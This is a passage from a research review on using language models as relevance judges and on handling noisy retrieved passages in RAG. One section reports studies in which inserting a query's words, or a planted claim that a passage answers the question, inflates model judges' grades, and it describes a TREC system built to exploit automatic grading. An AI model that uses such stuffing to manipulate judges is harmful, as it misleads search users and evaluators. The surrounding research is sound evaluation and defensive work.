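Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, directly measured models' errors on single passages. They took web search questions and passages from TREC's Deep Learning track for 2019 and 2020, where human assessors had graded the passages for relevance from 0 to 3. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters judged the same passages with variants of the UMBRELA prompt. One test asked only whether each passage was relevant, and a human grade of 2 or 3 counted as a yes.

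The models overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated 2% to 11%, depending on the model and the year. Cohen's kappa was between 0.16 and 0.42.

These percentages are shares of all passages, but a yes-or-no judge can overrate only irrelevant passages and underrate only relevant ones, so both errors look rarer than they are. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a large sample of the 2019 collection in which 27% of the passages were relevant. The last two columns are rough estimates, assuming that share, of how often each model misjudged each kind of passage in 2019. The same assumption also reproduces the kappa values below.

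| Model | Overrated | Underrated | Kappa | Irrelevant passages accepted | Relevant passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 0.30 | 26% | 41% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 0.25 | 52% | 14% |
| Mistral, 7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 0.37 | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 0.42 | 28% | 23% |

All four did worse than the invented judge on both kinds of error. Even Qwen, which agreed best with the assessors, accepted more than a quarter of the irrelevant passages and rejected nearly a quarter of the relevant ones. Underrating looks rare in this study mainly because relevant passages are rare. It may be the more serious problem for screening, since a generator can sometimes ignore a distractor but can't use a passage that the judge has removed.

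On the full 0-to-3 scale, the models overrated 45% to 67% of the passages, and kappa fell to between 0.09 and 0.24. Four grades leave more room for disagreement than two, so some of that drop is to be expected. Most of the errors were mild. The models often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2 but seldom a 3.

The graded prompt may be the better choice for a small judge. When Yu and colleagues converted the grades to yes or no, with 2 as the cut-off, they found less overrating than when they asked the yes-or-no question directly. This is likely because the model can give a grade of 1 to a passage that is on the topic but doesn't answer the question.

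### Whether confidence reveals the errors

Ignoring a model's least confident judgements would reduce the damage from errors only if the model were less confident when it was wrong. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. In the yes-or-no test, every model averaged over 95%, whether its judgements were right or wrong. When the models graded passages instead, Qwen's average on the 2019 passages was 97.7% for those it correctly accepted and 97.6% for those it wrongly accepted. Gemma was very slightly more confident when it was wrong.

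The probabilities may still be useful for sorting passages, because averages close to 1 can hide differences that matter on a logarithmic scale. A "Yes" with a probability of 0.99 has a log score of 4.6, and one with 0.999 has 6.9. But a simple rule such as "trust any verdict above 0.9" would probably let most of the errors through.

Asking the model to rate its confidence doesn't seem to work much better. Chen and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, grade passages and then rate their confidence in each grade from 0 to 100. The stronger models tended to give high ratings even to wrong grades. Llama 3 8B gave lower ratings to its mistakes, but also gave low ratings to many correct grades.

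Consistency is a more promising signal than confidence. Yu and colleagues sorted each question's passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, then had models choose between two passages from different groups, once in each order. Swapping the order changed the model's preference in 24% to 45% of the pairs. This happened in nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of the best passages with an unacceptable one. In about three quarters of the pairs where the preference changed, the model's confidence was above 0.95 both times.

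When the preference stayed the same in both orders, it was correct 85% to 93% of the time. Yu and colleagues interpret the reversals as a sign that the model does not distinguish between the passages, but a habit of favouring whichever passage comes first would also produce them. In either case, swapping the order identifies unreliable judgements far better than confidence does, though it takes a lot of compute and leaves a quarter to nearly half of the pairs undecided.

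### What inflates a grade

To find out what the models were responding to, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Switching between active and passive voice made little difference. Shortening a passage lowered its grade in all four models. Lengthening passages tended to raise low grades but sometimes lowered high ones.

The effect of lengthening is hard to interpret because the researchers chose passages by the grade the model first gave them. A passage that starts at 0 can only go up and one that starts at 3 can only go down, so almost any rewrite that disturbs the grades would produce some of this pattern. The effect of shortening is clearer, although Gemini itself checked that the meaning had survived. If the effect holds for real text, a RAG system that splits documents into very short passages may get more false rejections.

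The next experiment added one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had graded irrelevant. Below are the three versions for the question "do goldfish grow".

| Added sentence | Example | Effect on the grades |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that avoids the question's words | Orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| The question's words without an answer | "Goldfish" and "grow" are an example of word grouping | Gemma graded these about as high as real answers; Qwen mostly stayed at 0 |
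| The question itself | Do goldfish grow | Gemma gave most of these a 3; Mistral and Qwen resisted much better |

Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of 3s in the first row to a failure to recognise meaning without matching words. That is a little harsh, because the scale reserves 3 for passages dedicated to the question, and a single useful sentence in an otherwise unrelated passage should get a 2. But the grades of 1 are real errors. A screen with a cut-off at 2 would delete those passages even though they contain the answer. The passage about the Emperor riding "his usual grey" would risk being deleted for the same reason in the search for the colour of Napoleon's horse.

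The effect of the question's words on models' judgements was already known. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks. They noticed that many wrongly accepted passages contained the question's words but nothing useful. For a search on what a business architect does, GPT-4 accepted a passage that consisted mostly of questions about business architects and answered none of them.

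They then built passages that no reader could find relevant by inserting the question among 100 random words from a collection of English text. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these the top grade. Prompts that asked for an explanation or described the purpose of the search reduced the problem. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o gave every random passage a 0. When the researchers inserted the question into real but irrelevant passages, GPT-4o's grades rose by 0.16 on average, compared with 1.39 for Cohere's Command-R.

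Alaofi and colleagues also added a claim that the passage was dedicated to the question and contained the exact answer. The claim did not sway most of the larger models when the rest of the passage was random words, but it had slightly more effect when the passage was real text. Some of the smaller models were easily misled. This matters for systems that search the open web, where page owners can write whatever might get their pages judged relevant.

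In both studies, "not relevant" verdicts were more trustworthy than "relevant" ones. With the basic prompt, the assessors agreed with 84% of GPT-4o's "not relevant" verdicts but only 69% of its "relevant" ones. Several other models were right less than half the time when they called a passage relevant. These figures depend partly on how many of the retrieved passages are relevant (a third of them here), so they would change with a different retriever.

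Retrieval makes the problem worse. Search systems choose passages because they resemble the question, so the irrelevant passages they return are more likely than most text to have the features that inflate grades. A judge that rejects nearly all random passages may still accept many of the irrelevant ones that a search system returns.

However, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) conclude in *LLMs as Assessors* that matching words aren't a major cause of false acceptances. Among irrelevant Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked highly, they found a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 between an article's BM25 (word-matching) score and the probability of relevance from Llama 3.1 8B. But nearly all of these articles probably contained many of the question's words, which leaves little variation for a correlation to pick up. The experiments that insert words into a passage are a more direct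 test.

### Whether a correct verdict rests on the right text

A judge can also accept a relevant passage for a bad reason. If it accepts an article that contains the answer because the title matches the question, its verdict is correct, but it would have accepted the article even if the answer were missing.

Saha and colleagues used a Wikipedia collection from 2009 and 2010 in which human assessors had highlighted all the text relevant to each of 120 questions. They gave the models the relevant articles and six worked examples, and asked them to copy out the relevant parts. Precision here is the share of the model's selection that the assessors had highlighted, and recall is the share of the assessors' highlights that the model selected.

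On the 2009 articles, with one set of examples, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.72. With longer articles as examples, its recall rose to 0.81, but its precision fell to 0.58. Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.71 with those same examples. Llama's recall is misleadingly high because it selected more than half of the article about 81% of the time, and selecting the whole article would always give perfect recall.

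Both models did worse when the relevant text was in several places. Llama's precision also tended to fall when the relevant text was a small part of a long article. Splitting documents into short passages should reduce this problem in RAG, since each passage contains less irrelevant text.

Saha and colleagues' experiment shows that a correct verdict on a document doesn't mean the model can locate the evidence precisely. It can't show what caused any particular verdict, because it asked for the relevance verdict and the highlighted text in separate prompts. A model might have judged an article on the right sentence and then copied too much around it. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay and colleagues report a related weakness at TREC 2024, where the model and the assessors each sometimes made inferences that the other would not accept, but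 the model did so more often.

### When the same judge selects and evaluates

Suppose a developer filters passages with a model and then uses the same model to check whether the remaining passages are relevant. If the model grades each passage the same way both times, it will approve all of them. The invented judge kept 4.5 answer passages and 3 noise passages on average, so its true precision was 60%, but its own grades would give a precision of 100%.

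Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object to the TREC 2024 results on the grounds that grading a passage and reranking it are the same task, since both predict how relevant it is. A model's grades may therefore rank passages well without being a valid measure of how good a ranking is. Their argument builds on *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an earlier warning they co-wrote.

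Researchers tested the objection by entering a system designed to exploit automatic grading. It pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, then used GPT-4o to grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. The system ranked fifth on UMBRELA's automatic grades and 28th on the human grades.

One experiment simulated what would happen if every team used the judge, by reranking all the TREC 2024 entries with UMBRELA's grades. The entries were then evaluated twice, once with those grades and once with human ones. Twelve systems had nDCG scores above 0.95 on UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human grades. Among the top 60 systems, tau between the two rankings fell from about 0.85 before the reranking to 0.63 after it. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the two sets of grades put most pairs of systems in opposite orders, although five systems are too few for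 a reliable figure.

Even without the reranking, agreement was weaker among the best systems. Tau was 0.89 for all the entries but only 0.51 for the top 20. The weaker entries raise the overall figure because it is easy to agree that a very bad system is worse than a good one. Developers usually want to compare two good versions of the same system, which is harder.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that language-model judges also favour rankings produced by other language models. They built a reference ranking by sorting BM25's top 100 passages by human grade. On the human grades for 2019, this ranking scored 0.892 and the best language-model reranker scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro did the grading, the reference ranking scored 0.864 and every language-model reranker scored higher, up to 0.947.

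Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards rankers based on language models. The judge had no information about what had produced each ranking, so the likely explanation is that the judge and these rankers overrate the same passages. In RAG, a judge placed after a language-model reranker is therefore a less independent check than one might expect, because it may well overrate the same distractors.

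The circularity objection is much stronger against using a model to measure a search system than against using it inside one. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, reranking with UMBRELA's grades consistently improved the search systems' scores on the human grades. Another of their entries reranked the organisers' baseline with a model's grades, which moved it from ninth place to fourth on the human grades. So the models' grades contained useful information about relevance, even though they exaggerated the improvement. A developer who screens passages with a model can avoid circularity by checking the results against human grades or the correctness of the final answers.

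There is less evidence that model judges prefer text written by language models, which would lead them to favour machine-written web pages over human ones. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages and had Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. The rewritten passages did not get higher grades overall, and slightly more of them got low ones. The study tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, so another pair might behave differently.

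### Human disagreement and larger judges

Defenders of automatic judging point out that human assessors disagree too. In the Brazilian study, the auditors gave unanimous grades to only 54% of the query-document pairs, so no judge could have agreed with all of them on the rest. For 18% of all pairs, at least one auditor gave the lowest grade and another gave the highest. Some of this disagreement is reasonable. One query asked for the "rules of procedure", which both the court and its training institute have, so the auditors could interpret it differently.

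But the models also made errors where the auditors all agreed. Of the 360 pairs that the auditors unanimously graded as irrelevant, GPT-5 mini gave about half a higher grade, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about a quarter. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the auditors saw a title and summary and could open the document, whereas the models received the full text and may have given credit for passing mentions. Even so, ambiguity in the queries can't explain most of these errors.

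Adding a second model may help less than adding a second person. Weighted kappa between the automatic judges in that study ranged from 0.63 to 0.91. The highest value came from one model with two different prompts, but different models also agreed with each other more than they agreed with the auditors. When two judges make the same errors, the second will probably accept a passage that the first wrongly accepted.

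Another reply is that the models in the overrating study were small, which is true. The difference between GPT-4o and the weaker models in the experiments with inserted questions suggests that better models are harder to fool. But small judges are still used, as in the system Irankhah and colleagues entered in this year's TREC, so their weaknesses still matter in practice.

Some larger judges make a different kind of error from smaller ones: they are too strict. When Saha and colleagues asked for yes-or-no verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 90% to 94% of the relevant articles but also about 70% of the highest-ranked irrelevant ones. GPT-4.1 mini accepted only 20% to 22% of those irrelevant articles, but only 61% to 72% of the relevant ones. Used as a filter, it would remove far more noise than Llama but also discard about a third of the relevant articles.

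OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed a similar tendency on a different task, matching images with captions. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) concludes that o3 comes close to being another annotator but can't replace one. In one of the paper's tests, 83% of the matches o3 accepted were correct, but it missed about a third of the matches a human expert accepted.

Language models often overrate relevance, but not always, and older work also found strict judges. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* reported that GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC's assessors on 90% of irrelevant documents but only 50% of relevant ones. When Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-4 with one of their prompts, the assessors agreed with 94% of its "relevant" labels but judged about a third of the documents it rejected to be relevant.

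There is less evidence on the largest models of 2026, and some of it is about judging answers, which looks easier than judging passages. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three human annotators graded the same answers from four models. Kappa was between 0.82 and 0.88, far higher than in any of the passage studies. That figure shouldn't be applied to passages, because people often disagree about which ones are relevant. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more generous than the annotators to all four models, by 2.0 percentage points for its own answers and 0.9 to 1.5 for the others. That difference is too small to establish that it prefers its own work.

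If each judge consistently graded too high or too low, a developer could correct for it by moving the cut-off. Chen and colleagues found that changing the prompt can have a similar effect. They told models to adopt different personalities, and a disagreeable one improved agreement with human grades for all five models. For DeepSeek-V3, kappa on one collection rose from 0.275 to 0.308. They argue that training on human feedback makes models too agreeable, which inflates their grades. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and the improvement is small.

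A larger correction needs human grades. Chen and colleagues also collected model grades and confidence ratings under eleven personality settings and trained a simple classifier to combine them, using human grades for 10% of the passages. The classifier matched the remaining human grades better than the best single personality did. Each grade and each confidence rating takes a separate call, so screening 20 passages this way would take 440 calls.

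## The case for a generator that needs no screening

A judge improves an answer only when it removes a passage that would have misled the generator. If the generator would have ignored the passage anyway, the judge only adds computation and a risk of deleting evidence. People who prefer not to filter passages therefore focus on making the generator better at ignoring misleading ones.

Deleting an answer passage is a judge's most damaging mistake, and the risk grows with the number of facts a question needs. If a judge keeps each needed passage with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, it keeps all *m* of them with probability rᵐ. Qwen 3 8B, which agreed best with the assessors in the study of small judges by Yu and colleagues, kept roughly 77% of relevant passages. At that rate, it would keep both passages for a two-fact question 59% of the time, and all three for a three-fact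 question 46% of the time. The loss is smaller when several retrieved passages state the same fact.

Retrieval often finds too little of the needed evidence for a filter to discard any safely. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) retrieved passages from 609 news articles to answer questions that each need two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. Filtering those ten passages can lower the second figure but cannot raise it.

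The generator is also better placed to decide which passages matter because, unlike a pointwise judge, it can use one passage to interpret another. In many systems the judge is also a smaller and cheaper model, so a weaker model filters the generator's input. If noisy passages mislead the generator too easily, developers can train it on such passages, which adds no computation when a user asks a question.

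### The claim that random passages help

The boldest version of this view, that noise can help a generator, comes from *The Power of Noise*. Cuconasu and colleagues tested how different kinds of passage affect answers to Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. They used only questions with answers of at most five tokens.

They tested Llama 2, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. To save memory, they stored each parameter in 4 bits, which loses some precision. They limited every response to 15 tokens.

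The main experiment used 10,000 questions, and every prompt contained the annotated answer passage. The researchers then added either distractors from the retriever's top results or random Wikipedia passages. The table gives accuracy when the answer passage came last, right before the question. Only Llama 2 could fit 14 extra passages in its prompt.

| Passages added to the answer passage | Llama 2 | MPT | Phi-2 | Falcon |
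|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 21.5% | 44.4% | 43.3% |
| 8 distractors | 37.5% | 19.4% | 34.2% | 24.2% |
| 8 random passages | 56.1% | 29.1% | 42.6% | 37.0% |
| 14 distractors | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| 14 random passages | 58.6% | – | – | – |

Distractors greatly reduced accuracy for every model except MPT, which performed poorly to begin with. Random passages did much less harm and sometimes raised accuracy. But a single random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 48.6%, and it took a dozen to raise it clearly above the starting point. Falcon's accuracy never rose. When the answer passage came first, with 14 random passages between it and the question, Llama 2's accuracy was only 35.3%.

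The well-known figure of 35% comes from a more realistic experiment, in which the prompt held whatever the retriever returned. With four retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of the questions correctly. Placing 15 random passages before them raised this to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or about 35% of the original score. Posts from Reddit worked even better (27.9%), as did strings of random words (26.3%). Cuconasu and colleagues suggested retrieving three to five passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random ones.

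This was always a rather weak argument against screening, because the same experiments showed that distractors do harm, and a judge is supposed to remove distractors. But it did undermine the assumption that a cleaner prompt is always better.

Cuconasu and colleagues offered a tentative explanation based on attention. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight *aᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. Their entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention:

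H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

The entropy of the attention weights, H, is 0 if one token gets all the weight and log *n* if *n* tokens share it equally. Earlier research had linked extremely low entropy to degenerate output, and adding random passages roughly tripled the entropy. The proposed explanation is that random text keeps the model from concentrating its attention on too few tokens.

This explanation is incomplete, because a longer prompt has more tokens to attend to, so entropy tends to rise whatever text is added. Distractors also lengthen the prompt, yet they lowered accuracy. The comparison covered only the answer passage alone and the answer passage with random ones, so it can't show what entropy contributes. Cuconasu and colleagues left the question open.

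### What happened under other settings

Two years later, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments with Llama 2 and MPT. Under the original settings, their results nearly matched the original ones. Llama 2 scored 56.5% with the answer passage alone and 58.7% with 14 random passages added. They then changed the settings to find out what the effect depended on.

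Mazuryk and colleagues first tested whether low numerical precision explained the gain from adding random passages. With 16 bits per number instead of 4, Llama 2 no longer gained, scoring 60.9% with the answer passage alone and 53.6% with 14 random passages added. MPT still gained. They conclude that low precision was not the main cause, which fits the results for MPT but not for Llama 2. In a later run at 16 bits, Llama 2's two scores were almost equal.

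Newer models mostly did worse with random passages, even with the original prompt and 15-token limit. Adding 14 random passages lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 72.4% for Mistral 7B, from 71.3% to 68.6% for Falcon 3 7B, and from 59.6% to 52.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3 8B was a very strange exception, rising from 14.6% to 67.9%.

When Llama 3 had only the answer passage, it often continued the prompt as if it were a form to fill in. 73.6% of its responses contained a placeholder, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and 98.5% of those responses were wrong. Adding random passages happened to prevent this, so the improvement had little to do with noise.

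Mazuryk and colleagues then made three cumulative changes to the prompt and the output limit. All scores below are at 16-bit precision.

| Settings | Llama 2, answer passage only | Llama 2, 14 random passages added | Llama 3, answer passage only | Llama 3, 14 random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15 tokens | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat template added | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
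| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Instruction revised | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

A chat template is the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Developers train chat models with these markers, but the original experiments left them out. With the template, the models began to reply in full sentences, and the 15-token limit cut them off. When asked where the surname Mora comes from, one model got as far as "The answer can be found in Document [20971040](Title: M". Among Llama 2's wrong answers, 54% were cut off when it was given only the answer passage and 69% when it was also given 14 random passages. For Llama 3, the shares were 46% and 74%.

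Raising the limit to 100 tokens fixed most of this, but random passages still helped. Llama 2 now gained 14 points from them, far more than in the original experiment. The likely cause was the instruction to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. That string appeared in 52% of Llama 2's wrong answers even when the model had only the passage containing the answer. Sometimes the model gave an answer and then added "NO-RES".

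The last change removed that option along with the request for at most five tokens. Accuracy rose sharply, and random passages no longer helped. Adding 14 of them lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points across all five models. A different wording, which asked for a short answer and allowed the model to say it was unsure, gave more mixed results, with Qwen 2.5 gaining 2.2 points and Llama 2 losing 5.

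The original gain seems to have come largely from the baseline's prompt and token limit, which caused errors unrelated to reading. Random passages sometimes reduced those errors. However, the reproduction scores by string matching, so a 100-token response can be marked correct for copying most of the answer passage, which could hide small differences between prompts. It also removes "NO-RES", which suits a test where the answer is always present, but a real system needs some way to abstain.

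Mazuryk and colleagues used the revised settings only on prompts that contained the annotated answer passage. They repeated the experiment behind the 35% figure with the original prompt and saw the gain again, but they did not repeat it with the better prompt. The gain would probably shrink there too, though nobody has shown this.

The finding that distractors hurt accuracy has held up better. In the reproduction, four distractors cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.5% to 37.8%. When many passages were added, both models did best with the answer passage right before the question. These results also come from old models and the original strict prompt, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a current generator would lose.

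With a sensible prompt, even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lose very little performance when given 14 random passages. This result supports the case against screening, although retrievers seldom return random passages.

### Training on good and bad passages

One remedy for an easily distracted generator is to train it on prompts that include irrelevant passages. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) say that after such training, a relevant passage should improve the answer, and an irrelevant one should leave it no worse than the model's closed-book answer.

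Llama 2 13B did not meet this standard. When asked who played Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, it correctly answered Steve Burton without any passage. It got the question wrong after being given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper Barrett.

Yoran and colleagues first tried a filter, which is a good test of the drawbacks of screening. The generator answered each question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it (closed-book). A small model trained on natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another) then estimated the probability that the passage supported the first answer. The system used that answer if the probability was at least 0.5 and the closed-book answer otherwise. For questions with several steps, it discarded the whole result unless the retrieved text supported the answer to every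 step.

The table shows Llama 2 13B's scores out of 100 on five benchmarks. Questions in 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle, such as where Isabella of Bourbon's father died, need a chain of facts. StrategyQA and Fermi depend more on reasoning and estimation, with questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros.

| Benchmark | No passage | Top Google result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
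|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

The filter worked almost perfectly against random passages. It also prevented the small losses that retrieval caused on StrategyQA and Fermi. But on 2WikiMQA, where retrieval had added 24 points, the filter cut that gain by 16 points.

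Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases from each of Natural Questions and 2WikiMQA in which the filter had rated the passage as giving little support for the answer, but retrieval had led to the right answer. In about half of them, the filter was wrong and the passage did support the answer. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was correct but the passage did not state it outright. The generator may have combined the passage with information from its training. A better filter would correct the errors in the first group but might still reject passages that help without containing the answer.

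The filter had only 407 million parameters, so a current language model would surely make fewer mistakes. The 16-point loss shows how much a strict filter can hurt performance, but it isn't an estimate of the loss from screening now.

Training worked better. For each question, or each step of a longer one, Yoran and colleagues put one passage *r* in front of the question *q* and trained the model to produce the correct answer *a*, by minimising

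−log p(a | r, q)

They drew *r* with equal probability from the top search result, a low-ranked result and a random passage. The model can lower this loss by using a good passage, but it has to ignore a random one and rely on what it has already learned. The training used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and about 400 to 500 from each of two other benchmarks, and took at most a few hours on a single graphics processor.

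With a random passage, the models trained on a mix of passages scored 33.8 on Natural Questions, 41.6 on 2WikiMQA and 69.9 on StrategyQA. Models trained and tested without any passages scored 34.1, 42.2 and 69.8, so the random passage did almost no harm. Models trained only on top results did worse with a random passage, scoring 31.4, 37.5 and 66.9. With the top search result, both groups scored about the same, so training on the mix lowered scores very little when retrieval was good.

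Some of the improvement came from training on the task itself. With the top Google result, the trained 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.7 on Natural Questions, while an untrained Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored at most 42.4. Yoran and colleagues take this as a sign that size alone doesn't make a model good at using retrieved text. The smaller model scored only 42.8 when trained without passages, about level with the larger one, so most of its lead came from training with passages. But training on top results alone worked just as well (46.3), so learning to ignore noise doesn't explain the lead.

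The training also didn't transfer perfectly. On Bamboogle, a model trained on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA scored 64.7 when given the top result, while the untrained model scored 68.0. When given a random passage, the trained model did better (43.6 against 39.5). Bamboogle has only about 120 questions, so these differences are uncertain.

A more basic concern is that this method always rewards an answer, so the model learns to guess when the passage is useless and it doesn't know the answer itself. Yoran and colleagues reduced this risk for Natural Questions by leaving out questions that a much larger model couldn't answer, but they couldn't be sure that the smaller model knew the answers to the rest. They also trained on one passage per question or step, and many of the bad passages were off-topic. More recent methods train on hard distractors or, as in the NoisyBench benchmark work, reward a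 model for picking out the useful information.

As models improve, the choice of training method seems to matter less. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on four question-answering benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, the best method beat the worst by 11.1 points with Llama 2 7B and by 7.8 points with Llama 3 8B. For Llama 3, training on a random passage from the top 20 search results scored 48.3, within a point of the best method and slightly above Yoran and colleagues' method.

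Models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from passages that contained the answer, while larger models did better with randomly chosen passages.

Ding and colleagues suggest that systems with powerful models can replace elaborate filtering with simple retrieval. That goes further than their experiments, which compared ways of training a generator and included no judge that removed passages before the generator answered. The generator also still needed training. Llama 3 scored only 34.8 without it, although part of that gap is probably due to the short answer format that exact match requires.

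### Giving the model more to read

A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) offers another way to avoid screening. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 could already process 2 million tokens. That is less than a thousandth of the Wikipedia collection in *The Power of Noise*, so a retriever is still necessary. But the retriever could return thousands of passages, or whole documents, and leave the selection to the generator.

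Banerjee and colleagues' study of news articles gives some recent support for this. In one condition, the model received the ten best passages from a search. In the other, it received every article that contained a needed fact, mixed with 20 other articles, averaging about 241,000 characters in total.

| Model | Ten retrieved passages | Source articles plus 20 others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
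| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

The comparison favours the long prompts because they always contained the evidence, while the search could miss it. With only 50 questions, each percentage could easily be off by 10 points or more. Still, the models answered most questions correctly with 20 unneeded articles in the prompt. The researchers drew those articles from the rest of the collection without choosing them to mislead, so many were probably easy to ignore.

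A fairer comparison used questions about research papers in language processing. Models received either the full text of 11 papers, one with the answer and ten others from the same field, or passages retrieved from those papers. All five models tested scored higher with the full papers than with the best retrieval set-up, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 with the full papers and 0.54 with three retrieved paragraphs. With retrieval, the models refused to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers. A small *k* in effect screens passages strictly by similarity score, so it can remove useful evidence, as any screen can.

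When the evidence is easy to tell apart from the surrounding text, length hardly affects the best models' accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts among unrelated one-sentence facts and asked a question that needed both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters.

Simple pipelines have also done well against more complicated ones. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) retrieved passages and put them in their original document order. With the same number of tokens, this matched or beat two multistage systems, ReadAgent and RAPTOR, on several benchmarks. Both systems rely on summaries of the document, so the result is more a reason to doubt complexity in general than a test of a relevance judge.

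The obvious drawback of long prompts is the amount of text the model must process for every question. The news prompts in the study by Banerjee and colleagues were about 25 times as long as ten retrieved passages. As a compromise, *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) proposes feeding the model a long context in smaller windows, one after another, which cut token use by more than half on average. The most promising windows had to come first, because models tended to produce wrong answers from irrelevant passages when they should have indicated that the information was missing.

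There is also evidence that length alone harms performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and inserted filler between the information and the question. They separately checked whether the model could still copy the original problem word for word. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

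The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, and only the distance between the information and the question remained. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy dropped from 62.8% to 41.7% on the multiple-choice questions and from 57.3% to 7.3% on the coding problems. Its accuracy also fell by up to 20% when the information was right next to the question, with 30,000 blank tokens in front of both.

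Twenty passages of 100 words total about 3,000 tokens, so most RAG prompts are much shorter than this. But with 3,750 masked tokens, Llama had already lost between 2 and 11 points, depending on the task. Even passages that a small generator ignores completely may therefore lower its scores.

Larger models were steadier. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school mathematics and 1 point on the multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. An older Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, a drop so much larger than the others that something besides length may have caused it. All of these models are now well behind the frontier. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash suggest that length affects newer models less, though their task was to combine two facts, which is easier than solving a mathematics problem.

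Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant parts of the long text, then answers from a new prompt that contains only those parts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions over a 32,000-token set of documents rose from 68.4% to 72.4%.

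The remedy is still a form of screening, done by the generator itself, because the generator can use only what it has copied. Like any other screen, it can therefore discard useful evidence. Du and colleagues left the smaller open models out of the document test because those models often failed to find the evidence, which made their answers worse than if they had read the whole text.

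## How much noisy context harms recent models

Distractors seriously hurt the performance of Llama 2, a very old model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash performed well with far longer prompts, but most of the extra text was easy to ignore. These results don't establish whether distractors are still a serious problem for a capable model.

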